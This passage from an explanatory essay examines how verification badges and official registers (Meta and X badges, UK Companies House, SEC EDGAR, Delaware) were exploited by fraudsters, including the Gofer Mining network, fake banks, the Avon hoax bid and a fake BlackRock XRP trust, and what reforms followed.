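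Google's position is defensible if a panel is just a summary of what the web contains. People don't read it that way, though. When ProPublica asked the co-founder of a talent agency, who had lost his badge, whether he was really a musician, he replied, "If you Google me you can see that I am." (He denied knowing anything about a paid scheme.)

Anyone who looked up one of these clients would have found streaming profiles, press coverage and a Google panel that all agreed. But one operation had produced the profiles and the coverage, which in turn had produced the panel. At least ten of the articles, about different people, used the same sentence ranking the subject among the best-known musicians of his generation. Someone reading a single application would have had no reason to notice, but searching for that sentence would have exposed the trick.

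By Goldman's test, the panel added very little. Google's stated criteria would admit any musician, real or invented, who had streaming profiles and articles, so the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

It is less clear how much the panels influenced Meta. The person with direct knowledge said the operation worked to make its clients appear as musicians in search results, so the sellers evidently thought those results mattered. Meta did not explain how its reviewers weighed search results, and it declined to say whether any employee or contractor was involved. If an insider was helping, the fake careers would have mattered less than they seem to.

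Most of the clients were who they said they were. The surgeon's badge, for example, correctly identified him as the account's owner, but he got it by posing as a musician. Some clients also had a decent reason for wanting a badge. Models told ProPublica that impostors copied their accounts to cheat their fans, and that extortionists got accounts removed with false reports and then charged to restore them. An invented music career gave people in that position a way to get protection that the rules reserved for the famous.

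### When anyone could buy the mark

In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company began selling its blue checkmark for $8 a month. Within days, someone bought one for an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. The real Eli Lilly had to apologise for the false message, and Twitter stopped selling the badge for several weeks.

That impostor needed no encyclopedia entry or songs. The checkmark was convincing because Twitter had for years chosen who could have it, and buyers now benefited from that selection without going through it. Reputable early members had similarly made the website seals that Edelman studied convincing. In *Renting credibility*, written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) object that the badge kept its old appearance after its meaning changed.

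The European Union eventually fined X for this. Its Digital Services Act bans deceptive design on online platforms. The European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) concluded that X deceived users by putting the checkmark on "verified accounts" when anyone could pay for it. The fine also covered failures over X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data. At the time, a subscriber needed a profile picture, a display name and a phone number for the checkmark, according to Android Central's *The EU just slapped X with a €120 million fine*.

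X has since changed the label from "verified" to "premium", according to AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). The new label accurately tells readers that the account holder has a subscription, but they may not notice it because the mark itself looks the same. Samyn and Rossetti also want X to change how its algorithm treats the badge. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the compliance plan that the Commission accepted in July 2026 deals with the other two breaches.

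X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026. In September the US Justice Department applied to support the appeal, and the Commission said it would defend its decision (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). In its public statement, the department argued that the Commission had overreached by trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. X could win on that ground without the court finding that the checkmark was clear to users.

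### What X and Meta check now

Under X's December 2025 requirements, a personal badge shows that someone paid and gave a phone number. X also began selling organisations a separate gold badge in 2023. The different colour helps readers identify the type of account, but the badge is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, and a company registration can be very weak evidence.

Meta's paid badge, Meta Verified, requires more than payment. It began in Australia and New Zealand in 2023 at $11.99 a month on the web or $14.99 through a phone app (MPR News, 2023). Meta has required subscribers to provide government identification that matches the name and photograph on their profile and, in some regions, a video selfie. These requirements check the person as well as the account, and a prankster posing as a drug company would have found them much harder to meet than filling in a payment form.

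Meta later extended the subscription to businesses. It also let everyone who had earned a badge under the earlier rules keep it, so some Instagram badges are based on fame and others on an identity document.

In July 2026 Meta introduced another badge, Facebook Verified, which is free. Meta awards it after comparing a video selfie with the photos already on the user's profile. PPC Land reports that the badge is meant to confirm that a real person is behind the profile, and that only adults' personal profiles qualify, not businesses' Pages.

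In *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge*, written for the British group Clean Up the Internet, Babbs and Stewardson (2026) point out that the user appears to supply both likenesses being compared. GAO's investigator likewise matched the photograph on his licence because he had put it there. The new badge might still have stopped Andrew Walz, whose face belonged to no real person and could not easily have appeared on video in 2020. Meta has not explained how it will deal with synthetic faces now, set a public limit on how many accounts one face can verify, or announced a plan to repeat the check if a profile changes.

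British law requires the largest platforms to offer users a way to verify their identity, and the regulator, Ofcom, consulted in 2026 on what should count. Babbs and Stewardson conclude that Facebook Verified would arguably satisfy much of the draft guidance, though it might fail on reliability. One reason is that the draft measures a scheme largely against the purpose its provider chose for it, so a platform that promises very little can do well.

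### The case for paid badges

The old badges were free, but most people couldn't get one. Meta's paid badge cost about $144 a year at its 2023 web price, while clients paid $25,000 for a fake music career. Because the paid badge required identification, the surgeon could have used it to show that his account was his own without posing as a musician. The subscription also included extra protection against impersonators, which some of the models had wanted. A cheap, honest way to get a badge should shrink the market for dishonest ones, though it won't help people who mainly want to look famous.

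A card payment may also lead investigators to a person whose identity a bank has checked, because "know your customer" rules require banks to identify their clients. If the card is stolen, however, the payment leads to the card's owner. The platform normally learns only that the payment went through, and readers learn even less, so payment records are more useful for catching a fraudster afterwards than for deciding whether to believe an account today.

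A fee of $8 a month per account also raises the cost of running a thousand fake accounts to $8,000 a month, which should discourage pranksters but not necessarily a profitable fraud. The New Jersey ring took in about $30,000 per invented borrower, so paying $8 a month for each would have barely reduced its profit.

A platform that charges a monthly fee for badges also loses income whenever it refuses or removes one, so it has a reason to be lenient. Meta's free badge avoids that conflict of interest, but it requires a weaker check than the paid one.

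## The UK company register: Gofer Mining and the fake banks

Tom Barker got his company number from a register whose clerks checked little beyond the fee. Until recently, much the same was true of Companies House, which keeps the UK's official register of companies. The register shows each company's directors, main owners, address and accounts, and anyone can read it for free. But companies supply this information themselves, and the register has listed directors under the names Jesus Christ and Darth Vader. For most of its history, the agency had no power to verify what companies submitted, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026).

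A register like this can still be useful, because companies must state certain things in public, lying in a filing is a crime, and outsiders can look for the lies. It works badly when readers assume that an official has already checked the filings. People searched the register 16 billion times in 2025, and banks and other businesses use it in their checks against financial crime. It is hard to know how many of them mistook a filed document for a checked one, but some companies clearly hoped they would. Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals are setting up fake banks on Companies House* (2025) gives the example of Good Luck Grant Ltd, whose website advertised a "Central Banking Registration Number 64110". No such registration exists; 64110 is the code for central banking in a standard list of industries, and companies choose their own codes.

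### Gofer Mining

Tax Policy Associates is a British think tank run by Dan Neidle, a tax lawyer. A week after the article on banks, it published *Who is Michail Roerich* (2025), which traces a network of at least 60 companies. One of them tried to take over a real gold mine in Ukraine.

Gofer Mining plc joined the UK company register on 12 April 2019, a week after somebody created its web address. On 16 April, a small classified advertisement in The Times said that "Barclays PLC and its affiliated companies" had established it. About two months later, according to a Ukrainian journalist's blog, Gofer wrote to a village council near the mine. The letter described Gofer as part of the Barclays conglomerate, with more than 50,000 British shareholders. It also said that another shareholder, Grosvenor Barclay LLP, belonged to the Grosvenor Estate, Baroness Mone of the House of Lords and Robert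 Barclay of the banking family.

All of this was false. Barclays, the estate and the Mone family had nothing to do with it, and the Robert Barclay of the banking family died in 1690. But Grosvenor Barclay LLP had joined the register a month after Gofer Mining, and its listed members included a Robert Barclay. A councillor who looked it up might well have found that the official record matched the letter.

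Ukraine's government had already signed a deal to sell the mine to Avellana Gold, a real mining company. Gofer won a court judgment that blocked the sale. A commercial court and then Ukraine's Supreme Court later ruled for Avellana, although Tax Policy Associates thinks the judges never realised that Gofer was a fiction.

Tax Policy Associates attributes the first court's decision in Gofer's favour to the false claims. Avellana's chief executive, Brian Savage, says instead that corrupt Ukrainian judges and officials supported Gofer. If he is right, the Barclays story may not have persuaded the judges or officials, and the register mattered mainly because it provided a company that could sue. Both explanations could be partly true, since a judge who wants to favour a claimant still needs some grounds for doing so.

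During the dispute, the British Ukrainian Chamber of Commerce wrote to Companies House begging it to act against an obviously fraudulent company. Tax Policy Associates understands that Companies House did nothing. A different mining company fared better when Gofer proposed a deal unconnected to Ukraine. Gofer couldn't show that it had any funding, so the deal went nowhere.

### The accounts and their auditor

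Gofer filed its only accounts in November 2021. The 128-page document portrays a global mining group. Tax Policy Associates calls it easily the most impressive set of fake accounts it has seen.

The accounts came too late to explain the court order, because the mine dispute was over by the time Companies House received them. A slightly different version on Gofer's website dates from February 2020, according to the file's metadata, which was probably also too late. Nobody outside the network seems to know what the accounts were for. When Gofer approached the village council, it had little more than a register entry, a website, a classified advertisement and some related companies. That was apparently enough to get it into a serious legal fight with a real mining company.

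A specialist would have found many errors in the forged documents. They mention a balance sheet for 2018, the year before the company existed. They claim that Barclays gave a new mining company an unsecured ten-year loan at 0.5% interest. Some of the mineral figures are wrong by a factor of at least 1,000. Tax Policy Associates, which is usually critical of Companies House, accepts that the agency couldn't be expected to catch a forgery this sophisticated.

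Catching it should have been the auditor's job. An audit is supposed to be the one independent check on what a company writes about itself, and Gofer's accounts carried an audit report from Dr James Whitelaw of Smith Barclay LLP. Neither Whitelaw nor the firm ever held an audit licence, and Tax Policy Associates found no evidence that Whitelaw existed. The firm's ultimate owner was Michail Roerich. He was also Gofer Mining's chief financial officer, under the name Michail Sergios Kolpidis. A reader could have found the connection by looking up the auditor in the same register, but readers generally look up the company and take the auditor as given. (Tax Policy Associates is puzzled that the forgers didn't simply use the name of a well-known firm, since probably nobody would have noticed.)

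Gofer also had a listing with Dun & Bradstreet, which sells information about businesses around the world. Tax Policy Associates mentions the listing but doesn't explain how it came about. Business directories take much of their basic data from public registers, so this one most likely copied Gofer's entry from Companies House. In that case, a customer who looked Gofer up in both places would have read the same claim twice. Directories add information when they collect payment records or court judgments, but a bare listing shows only that the register has an entry. In 2023 Gofer also won an award as the year's most innovative international precious mining company. Tax Policy Associates describes the award as meaningless and paid for, much like the flattering articles about Instagram's invented musicians.

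### What Roerich says

Roerich replied to Tax Policy Associates before it published. He insists that Gofer Mining and the other companies are real, and says the group suffered politically motivated theft and persecution in Ukraine and parts of Africa. He says the group's money exists but is stuck in Ukraine.

He did admit knowing that Smith Barclay had no audit licence. He also admitted owning it, though he says he held it as a nominee, on somebody else's behalf. He acknowledged that Gofer Wealth plc, Gofer Mining's supposed parent, was never listed on a stock exchange, contrary to its filings. Even if somebody had prepared the accounts improperly, he argued, "it does not automatically mean they represent fake numbers".

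He is right as a matter of logic, but Gofer Wealth's accounts showed £1.7 billion in cash for five years running, with no interest, expenses or other entries. It is very hard to think of an honest company with accounts like that. Tax Policy Associates believes Roerich and unidentified associates committed several crimes, but it reports no prosecution.

### The fake banks

Gofer's accounts took skill to produce, but most of the false accounts that Tax Policy Associates found were crude enough for a computer to detect.

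A British company needs a letter from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, before it can put the word "bank" in its name, but it can choose "bank" as its industry code without permission. Tax Policy Associates wrote a program to find companies with a banking code that claimed more than £10 million in cash, or more than £100 million in any other balance sheet item. It then looked for any that the FCA didn't regulate. There shouldn't be any, because a banking business with that much money needs the FCA's authorisation.

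The search took three minutes and, according to the article's headline figure, found sixteen companies. The article discusses eighteen and clears two. One was an administrative company in the P&O group with the wrong code, and the other was probably an abandoned start-up that had issued a billion tiny shares. Another may only have made an accounting error, and a fourth wrote in to deny fraud, though its spokeswoman couldn't explain its figures. That leaves about fourteen suspicious companies. The program read only accounts filed electronically in the previous year, and up to a third of companies send theirs by post, so it may have missed others.

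The richest of them claimed £499.5 billion in cash, about three times the value of AstraZeneca, the drug company. Several had filed as dormant, meaning they had no transactions, while reporting fortunes that earned no interest. They could also avoid an audit, because British rules count a company with few staff and low turnover as small, however large its balance sheet.

One company, 1 Stallion Ltd, did file accounts with an audit report. The report named a real firm and accountant, who both told Tax Policy Associates that they had never seen the accounts. The audit fee was listed as £888 million. Tax Policy Associates suspects that somebody copied another company's accounts and multiplied every figure, including the audit fee, by a thousand.

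Some of these companies had credentials from elsewhere. One had a legal entity identifier, a code that companies need for certain financial trades. A company related to 1 Stallion had a genuine VAT number. Tax Policy Associates also links the Stallion group to a business that the FCA registered as a small payment institution, even though the business's first director was a company with obviously false accounts. The FCA had earlier refused a similarly named applicant that stopped answering its questions. Nobody has shown that the FCA gave any weight to the Companies House entries, and it probably did check who owned the business. But the warning signs were in a public register, and an FCA registration is much more useful to a fraudster than an industry code.

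### Did anyone believe the accounts?

Tax Policy Associates says it has evidence that some of these companies laundered money, deceived investors or lent credibility to frauds. It doesn't name a victim who read and relied on filed accounts. One person received a business proposal from a company in the Stallion group but turned it down. An Australian company that had once been in the same group as another of the "banks" went into liquidation amid accusations of fraud, but Tax Policy Associates doesn't suggest that anyone there had relied on the British accounts.

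The closest thing to a victim's story is a reader's comment under the article, describing a bogus takeover bid for a US-listed company in which a fake British bank vouched for the bidder's money. The reader thought the bank's entries at Companies House seemed to reassure people. That is plausible, but it rests on one stranger's recollection.

There is excellent evidence that people file false accounts, but little evidence that the accounts fool anyone. Some of these companies kept filing for years, which takes at least a little effort, so the accounts probably do fool some people. A person who loses money to a fake bank may have seen a website, a letter and a register entry without knowing which one persuaded them.

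### Identity checks for directors

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 changed Companies House's role. Its first new powers took effect in March 2024 and let the agency remove details that people had used without permission. Spotlight on Corruption reports that by May 2026 the agency had removed 73,000 incorporation documents and 260,000 addresses. Of those addresses, 145,000 were registered offices and the rest belonged to company officers. Gofer Wealth lost its Mayfair address this way after the building's owners complained. But when Companies House removed an address from one of the fake banks, the company changed it back twice.

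The larger change came on 18 November 2025, when Companies House began to require proof of identity from directors and "people with significant control" (a company's main owners or controllers). Its enforcement policy (Companies House, 2025) divides the process into two steps. First, people prove who they are through GOV.UK One Login, the government's sign-in service, or an authorised firm such as an accountant, and receive a personal code. Then they or their company must give Companies House that code and a statement that the check is complete. New directors must do this before they take up the post, and new controllers have 14 days. Existing directors had until their company's next annual confirmation statement, so the last deadline was 17 November 2026.

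When people use an accountant, Companies House relies on the accountant's check, and readers of the register rely on Companies House.

At the end of the twelve months, Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reported that around 90% of live companies had complied. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) gave a more exact figure of 88.1% for 11 November. Another 11.4% were on a path to "compliance or enforcement", a broad category because enforcement starts with a reminder. If the register still held about 5.5 million companies, as it did in March, roughly 650,000 had not yet met the requirements.

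The agency also announced more than 12 million verified appointments. An appointment is a post, so one person with ten directorships counts ten times. The number of personal codes is a better guide to the number of people, and Companies House had issued 3.81 million by March 2026. It had also made over 75,000 corrections to personal data because of the checks, which improved the register even if none of the errors was fraudulent.

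### Nearly a million letters

Between November 2025 and May 2026, Companies House sent 983,000 letters to businesses that had missed the new requirements. Spotlight on Corruption, which obtained the figure through a freedom of information request, says it is equivalent to almost a fifth of all companies on the register. The share of companies that received letters could be smaller, because one company can receive several. In May, 183,000 controlling shareholders were in default.

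Much of this is probably forgetfulness. Someone who both runs and owns a company verifies once but must supply the code twice, once for each role. Companies House told ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, that the second step is easy to miss (*Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance*, 2026). Some of the people in default had presumably already verified their identity.

*Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, by the software company Shareflo, reports that 52,397 private companies were seriously late with their confirmation statements on 1 September 2026 and had not been similarly late a year before. About a quarter of them had caught up by 19 September. Of the rest, 33,675 had at least one director who showed no sign of having verified their identity, and Shareflo suggests that many of these directors can't verify. Some may well be invented. But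 a company cannot file its statement until every director has verified, so one would also expect late companies to have directors who are ill, abroad, in dispute with their colleagues or no longer interested in the business. The 33,675 companies are therefore best treated as leads to investigate.

Penalties so far have mostly fallen on real people. In September 2026 a London court convicted three directors in the first identity verification cases brought by the Insolvency Service, the agency that investigates company misconduct. The agency's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports fines of £80 to £307, plus costs. Two of the directors had continued in their roles without verifying their identities, though both had verified by the hearing. The third had verified his own identity but allowed an unverified colleague to continue as a director. All three were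 also late filing a confirmation statement.

*360 directors convicted of filing offences in three months, Companies House says* (Young, 2026) reports that courts convicted 360 directors of filing offences in the first quarter of 2026, and that 23 directors were banned for a combined 70 years. Those figures cover filing failures in general. By June, referrals from Companies House had led the Insolvency Service to open 19 investigations into possible illegal activity. The investigations matter more than the fines, because a fraudster who expects to make thousands of pounds won't worry much about £307. Companies House also plans to mark overdue companies on the public register but has given no start date. That might do more good than the letters, since it would warn people about to rely on the entry. In *Reforms to Companies House*, the National Audit Office, the government's spending watchdog,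 is examining how well the agency is carrying out the programme.

### A real director of a false company

If every director on the register had passed the check, a reader would know that each is a real person who agreed to be linked to the company. How much would that have changed the Gofer case?

| False claim | Would today's identity checks stop it? |
|---|---|
| Robert Barclay, who died in 1690, is a member of Grosvenor Barclay LLP | Yes, unless a living person of that name took part |
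| The same man appears under different names in different companies | Probably, if he has to use the same code for each post |
| Barclays plc owns Gofer Wealth | Not yet, because the rules don't cover the officers of corporate owners |
| Dr Whitelaw is a licensed auditor | No, because auditors don't have to verify |
| Gofer Wealth has £1.7 billion in cash | No |

The reform works best against invented and stolen identities, and it would have made the Gofer network harder to build. But Roerich is by all accounts a real person, so he could presumably have passed the check and filed the same accounts.

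Tom Barker would also pass the identity check, because he is who he says he is, even though he still employs no surveyors. If he wanted to stay hidden, he could pay someone else to be the director, known as a front director. Front directors use their own passports and faces and consent to the appointment, but many know almost nothing about the business. An identity check will correctly confirm who they are, but it can't establish who gives them instructions.

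To address this, the law requires companies to name the people who really control them. But the company supplies those names, and if it also lists the front director as the controller, both entries will show a verified person. Acting as a nominee is legal in itself, and companies have ordinary reasons to appoint one. The difference between a nominee and a front is a private arrangement that no document check can reveal.

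Verification should still make fronts more expensive and riskier to use. Unlike an invented director, a recruited one wants money, risks a conviction and may talk to the police. A single code for each person should also make it easier to notice somebody who runs 80 unrelated companies, though a front with only one or two directorships won't stand out.

Spotlight on Corruption notes that the government has set no timetable for extending the checks to limited partnerships or to companies that serve as directors of other companies. The first director of the Stallion group's payment business was a company.

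Tax Policy Associates had proposed remedies aimed at the accounts. Companies would need the FCA's permission to choose a banking code, any company with more than about £10 million in assets would need an audit, and Companies House would confirm with the named auditor that it had done the work. Whitelaw's report would have failed that last check immediately. Asking the auditor is a better defence against a company like Gofer than looking at the finance chief's passport, because the auditor is outside the company.

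### The website flaw of March 2026

For nearly four months after the identity checks began, a stranger could file documents in a company's name without its permission.

John Hewitt, who works for a corporate services firm, discovered a flaw in the Companies House filing service on 12 March 2026. Anyone with a login could start a request to file for another company, fail to supply the secret code, and then reach that company's private dashboard by pressing the browser's back button a few times. Hewitt couldn't get a response from Companies House, so he contacted Neidle, who alerted the agency. It closed the filing service the next day, and Neidle (2026) then published the details in *Companies House flaw exposed five million directors and enabled company hijacking*. The service reopened on 16 March with the fault fixed.

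The site confirmed that somebody controlled an account, then treated this as authority to act for any company on the register. An account was not hard to get, because anyone could set up a company for £100.

Companies House's *WebFiling issue* (2026) dates the fault to a software update on 11 October 2025. The agency confirmed that a user could have seen directors' home addresses and full dates of birth, and could have filed new accounts or changes of director without consent. Existing documents were safe, as were the passport details and personal codes from the identity checks. The agency found "a very small number" of unauthorised accesses or attempted changes, which it believes are linked, and no evidence of wider abuse.

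It is a little uncertain how far an intruder could have got. With Neidle's permission, Hewitt submitted a change to Neidle's details, and the site issued a submission number, but the change never appeared on the record. Neidle thinks Companies House may have blocked that filing, since the agency accepts that other filings were possible. He worried most about small companies with good credit, because a criminal who replaced a company's directors might be able to borrow in its name. A lender who checked the register would then have found the criminal's details in the official record of a genuine company.

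The victim might not have noticed either, because the confirmation email for the test change went to Hewitt, who had made it, not to Neidle. Companies House has since advised companies to sign up for its free Follow service, which sends an alert whenever a new document appears on a company's public file, whoever submitted it.

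## False filings on official sites: Avon in 2015 and XRP in 2023

A false entry in a company register may take months to do harm, but traders react much faster. In 2015 and 2023, somebody moved a market by placing a false document on an American government website. Each hoax collapsed as soon as the company involved denied it.

### The bid for Avon

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American securities markets. Companies and investors send it documents through its EDGAR filing system, and anyone can read them on the SEC's website. On the morning of 14 May 2015, someone using the name of a nonexistent firm, PTG Capital Partners, filed an offer on EDGAR to buy the cosmetics company Avon for $18.75 a share, 181% above the previous day's closing price.

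*Bulgarian Man Arrested And Charged In Manhattan Federal Court*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, gives prosecutors' account of how PTG got into EDGAR. Someone registered an email address in the name of Steve Kohe on 16 April. Five days later PTG applied for access, naming Kohe as its chief compliance officer and giving London as its base. The form carried the stamp of a real Californian notary, who had not notarised it or let anyone use the stamp. Courthouse News, summarising the SEC's complaint, dates PTG's access to 14 May, the day of the offer. Both dates can be right if PTG applied in April and first got in that day.

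According to Gandel (2015), in *Here's how much the Avon stock fraudster who infiltrated the SEC made*, the SEC required only a form stating that the company was incorporated, a mailing address and a notary's confirmation. The notary was therefore the only outsider supposed to have checked anything. The SEC accepted the stamp, though a phone call to the notary would have exposed the forgery.

PTG didn't need Avon's passwords to make its filing. Primack (2015), in *SEC enables Avon stock scam, and doesn’t seem to care*, explains that Avon uses private codes to file as itself, but anybody with an EDGAR account could file a document about Avon. That document would then appear under Avon's name in a search. Genuine bidders use the same process to announce offers that the target may not want.

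The offer seemed plausible at first. Fox Business' *SEC Sues Over Alleged Hoax Avon Buyout Bid* notes that investors had been speculating about a takeover of Avon, and that the possible buyers included TPG Capital, a real investment firm with a name similar to that of the bidder, PTG. But the filing twice called the bidder "TPG", apparently because someone had copied TPG's wording. Reporters could find no trace of PTG on Google or LinkedIn, and its Texas law firm had false telephone numbers and addresses.

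### Half an hour of trading

Avon's shares rose from a low of $6.60 to a high of $8.00 in about half an hour. More than 17 million shares changed hands in that time, more than on an average full day, and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading three times. Bloomberg then reported that Avon considered the offer a fake. Avon issued its own press release later, about an hour and a half after the filing.

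Avon had more than 400 million shares outstanding, so a rise of $1.40 added roughly $560 million to its market value. Traders who fully believed the bid would have paid nearly $18.75, but the price covered only about 11% of the distance from the previous close to the offer. Very roughly, this implies that traders gave the bid one chance in nine, though the trading halts may have kept the price from going higher. A hoax about a large company can evidently work without convincing many people, as long as some traders think it might be true and want to buy before everyone else.

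Some of those traders may have been computer programs. Gandel mentions a joke at the time that the scheme could only have defrauded computers. Trading firms use software that reads new filings and places orders before a person could finish the first page. A program that treats EDGAR as a reliable source will react to a correctly formatted takeover offer without checking whether the bidder is known, unless someone has designed it to check.

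That is a joke, not a measurement, and neither the SEC nor the prosecutors said how much of the buying was automated when they announced their cases. Half an hour is also plenty of time for people to join in. An earlier hoax, which prosecutors attributed to the same trader, is another reason to doubt that speed explains everything. In December 2012, a false bid for Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory appeared on EDGAR after the market closed. The company warned before trading opened the next morning that the bid looked fake, but its shares still rose 4.6%.

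### The trader in Sofia

The SEC traced the Avon filing to an internet address in Sofia, Bulgaria, and compared trading in the affected shares. Three weeks after the hoax it sued Nedko Nedev, a trader there, along with several companies. In its June 2015 announcement, the SEC reported that a court had frozen two brokerage accounts holding about $2 million. The complaint covered three bids, with these figures from Courthouse News:

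| Date of bid | Target | Supposed bidder | Where the bid appeared | Rise in share price | Nedev's alleged gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2012 | Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory | PST Capital Group | EDGAR | 4.6% | None, as he didn't sell |
| 13 May 2014 | Tower Group, an insurer | Euroins, an insurer | Press release | 32% | $23,368 |
| 14 May 2015 | Avon | PTG Capital Partners | EDGAR | 20% | $4,879 |

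The Tower case is less clear than the table suggests. The SEC called the press release fraudulent, but prosecutors later described a genuine offer from Euroins, which Nedev was advising, and accused him of trading on inside knowledge of it.

The two hoax bids on EDGAR had almost identical wording, and both involved an invented London investment firm and the misused name of a Californian notary. The 2012 filing was still on the SEC's website when PTG applied in 2015, so the SEC already had an example of the fraud in its own database.

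Nedev sold almost half of one account's Avon position about 25 minutes after the filing, but Gandel reports that he still lost about $85,000 on Avon overall, and that the $4,879 was only the amount by which the hoax reduced his loss. The SEC alleges that two other traders, Burns and Murray, were behind a false bid for the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit, filed on EDGAR by a sham firm called ABM Capital, although Gandel had thought stakes as small as Nedev's were unlikely to attract copycats. Fitbit's shares rose more than 10%. Burns sold his options within 15 minutes for a profit of $13,008, and Murray made $3,118, according to the SEC's separate complaint against him.

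In March 2016 prosecutors announced that police had arrested Nedev in Bulgaria and that the United States would seek his extradition. The SEC's own case ended four years later. The SEC's *PTG Capital Partners, Ltd* (2020) reports that the court ordered Nedev, who had not defended the case, to pay a $470,000 penalty. The two companies that held the brokerage accounts agreed to pay $1 million in penalties and about $31,000 in profits and interest, without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC dropped PTG and PST from the case because they were fictitious.

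### The XRP trust

On 13 November 2023, someone registered an "iShares XRP Trust" with the state of Delaware. XRP is a cryptocurrency, and iShares is the fund brand of the asset manager BlackRock, which had nothing to do with the registration.

Traders took it seriously because of what had happened the week before. BlackRock had registered an "iShares Ethereum Trust" in Delaware, and within hours it applied to the SEC to launch a fund holding ether, another cryptocurrency. Anyone who spotted the Delaware entry could anticipate the news by a few hours. Observers reasonably concluded that a new iShares trust in Delaware meant BlackRock was planning a new fund.

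That rule works only while nobody has a reason to fake an entry, and traders create one by acting on such entries. The genuine registration also served as a template. According to CoinDesk's *Fake BlackRock XRP Filing Referred to Delaware Department of Justice*, the false entry was largely identical to it, down to the name of the BlackRock managing director listed as the trust's agent. Delaware requires every new entity to have such an agent in the state, but CoinDesk found that the forms seemed to require only a name and address, which anyone could have copied from the earlier entry. Delaware would not tell Axios whether it had checked the applicant's identity (Axios' *Fake filing spurs short rally during crypto ETF frenzy*).

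Blockworks' *Delaware refers XRP fake filing to state justice officials* reports that crypto enthusiasts noticed the entry on Monday afternoon. The Block, a crypto news site, reported it, and traders bought XRP. Estimates of the price rise range from 10% to nearly 13%, and CoinDesk reports that it happened within minutes. A Bloomberg analyst then wrote on X that BlackRock had told him the filing was false, and XRP lost its gains almost immediately.

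The Block's report came from the Delaware register, so checking it against the register would have been circular corroboration. Asking BlackRock was an independent check, and so was waiting a few hours to see whether an application reached the SEC. However, a trader who waited would have lost the head start that made the register entry worth watching.

Delaware's Department of State referred the matter to the state's Department of Justice. The entry was still on the website the following afternoon. According to *XRP mooned and tanked because of a fake BlackRock filing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023), some XRP fans still believed that BlackRock had merely registered the trust too early. Others began to question BlackRock's genuine ether registration. Axios thought these doubts might explain a dip in the price of ether.

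### What the two offices had confirmed

Primack asked the SEC why the false Avon bid was still on its website the day after it was widely known to be false. A spokesman replied that EDGAR "is a repository for what is filed, not what is accurate". The bid's presence on the site showed only that someone with an EDGAR account had submitted it. The SEC had not established that PTG existed, let alone that it had the money to buy Avon.

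Delaware could confirm slightly more, since its register did contain an entry for an iShares XRP Trust. Readers inferred that BlackRock had filed the form and was about to launch a fund. Even if BlackRock had filed it, the launch would have been a guess, since a company can register a trust and never use it.

It is hard to say how much the government websites contributed to either price rise, because traders will evidently act on much less than an official record. Tower's shares jumped 32% on a press release, with no EDGAR filing. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls that a false press release in 2021 about Walmart accepting Litecoin, a smaller cryptocurrency, sent the coin up 33%. But PTG sent out no press release, so any credibility its bid had came from EDGAR and the existing rumours about Avon.

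### EDGAR Next

The SEC has since changed how people get access to EDGAR through a reform called EDGAR Next. It adopted the reform in September 2024, began using a new application form on 24 March 2025 and applied the remaining rules to all filers from 15 September 2025.

Under the old system, anyone filing for a company used the company's codes. The SEC's *EDGAR Filer Access and Account Management* now requires each person to sign in individually through Login.gov, with a password and a second factor such as a code sent by text message. A company must normally name at least two administrators, who decide who else may file for it and confirm the list every year. This should make it considerably harder for a thief with stolen codes to file as Avon, and easier to trace a filing to one person's login.

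The SEC uses Login.gov's most basic level of service, though, which requires an email address, a password and the second factor, but no proof of identity such as a passport or driving licence. So the login doesn't "verify the identity and legitimacy" of the people managing financial data, which one member of the public who supported the change thought essential. The person who set up Steve Kohe's email account could have set up a Login.gov account for him too.

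Most of the protection against an invented company still comes from the application for access. The SEC continues to require a notarised signature, which can come from an online notary. SEC staff review every application and can ask for further documents. The new form asks whether a company is in good standing where it is incorporated, and whether anyone involved has broken securities laws. Answering "no" on good standing doesn't bar an applicant, and a fraudster can falsely answer "yes".

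These rules might have stopped PTG if a reviewer had looked for the company in the British Virgin Islands, where it claimed to be incorporated, or had phoned the notary. They give the reviewer more to work with but don't guarantee either check. According to the form, the SEC may also block a filing it has reason to believe is misleading. That is a stronger position than the spokesman took in 2015, but the SEC can use this power only after somebody becomes suspicious, and the Avon hoax was over in half an hour.

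The SEC also let existing filers enrol in EDGAR Next with their old codes as proof, without sending in notarised documents, according to *Keep Filing—Enroll in EDGAR Next Now* (2025). A sham company that got in under the earlier rules and kept its codes could presumably have enrolled the same way.

The reform could not have prevented the false XRP trust filing, because Delaware runs its own register. It does make fund applications filed with the SEC more reliable, because a hoaxer who wanted to follow the false trust with a false application in BlackRock's name would have to get into BlackRock's EDGAR account.

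### The case for open, fast filing

In 2015, EDGAR received about 4,000 filings a day, some of them hundreds of pages long, from more than 300,000 individuals and 28,000 companies and funds. The SEC can't check whether every filing is true before publishing it. If it tried, investors would get important news late, and anyone who knew what was in the queue could trade on it first.

Letting strangers file documents about a company also protects its shareholders. If Avon had been able to reject any filing that mentioned it, it would have stopped PTG, but managers afraid of losing their jobs could also have hidden a generous offer from shareholders.

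Even modest checks on access annoy honest filers. Directors and senior managers of listed companies have to report their own share dealings, and a corporate governance group warned the SEC that many would struggle with the new logins, though they can authorise someone else to file for them. Two filing companies asked for a way to speed up urgent applications for access. The SEC refused because it thought people would put off applying if they knew they could get faster processing.

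These are good arguments against checking every document, but they are much weaker against checking who is applying for an account. PTG applied 23 days before it filed its bid. The SEC could have spent two weeks finding out whether the company existed and still published the offer within seconds of receiving it. Gandel similarly argues that the SEC will never stop real companies from occasionally filing false statements, but should be able to keep out sham ones. The delay would be a problem for genuine newcomers in a hurry, such as a new investment firm trying to outbid a rival, but there can't be many of those.

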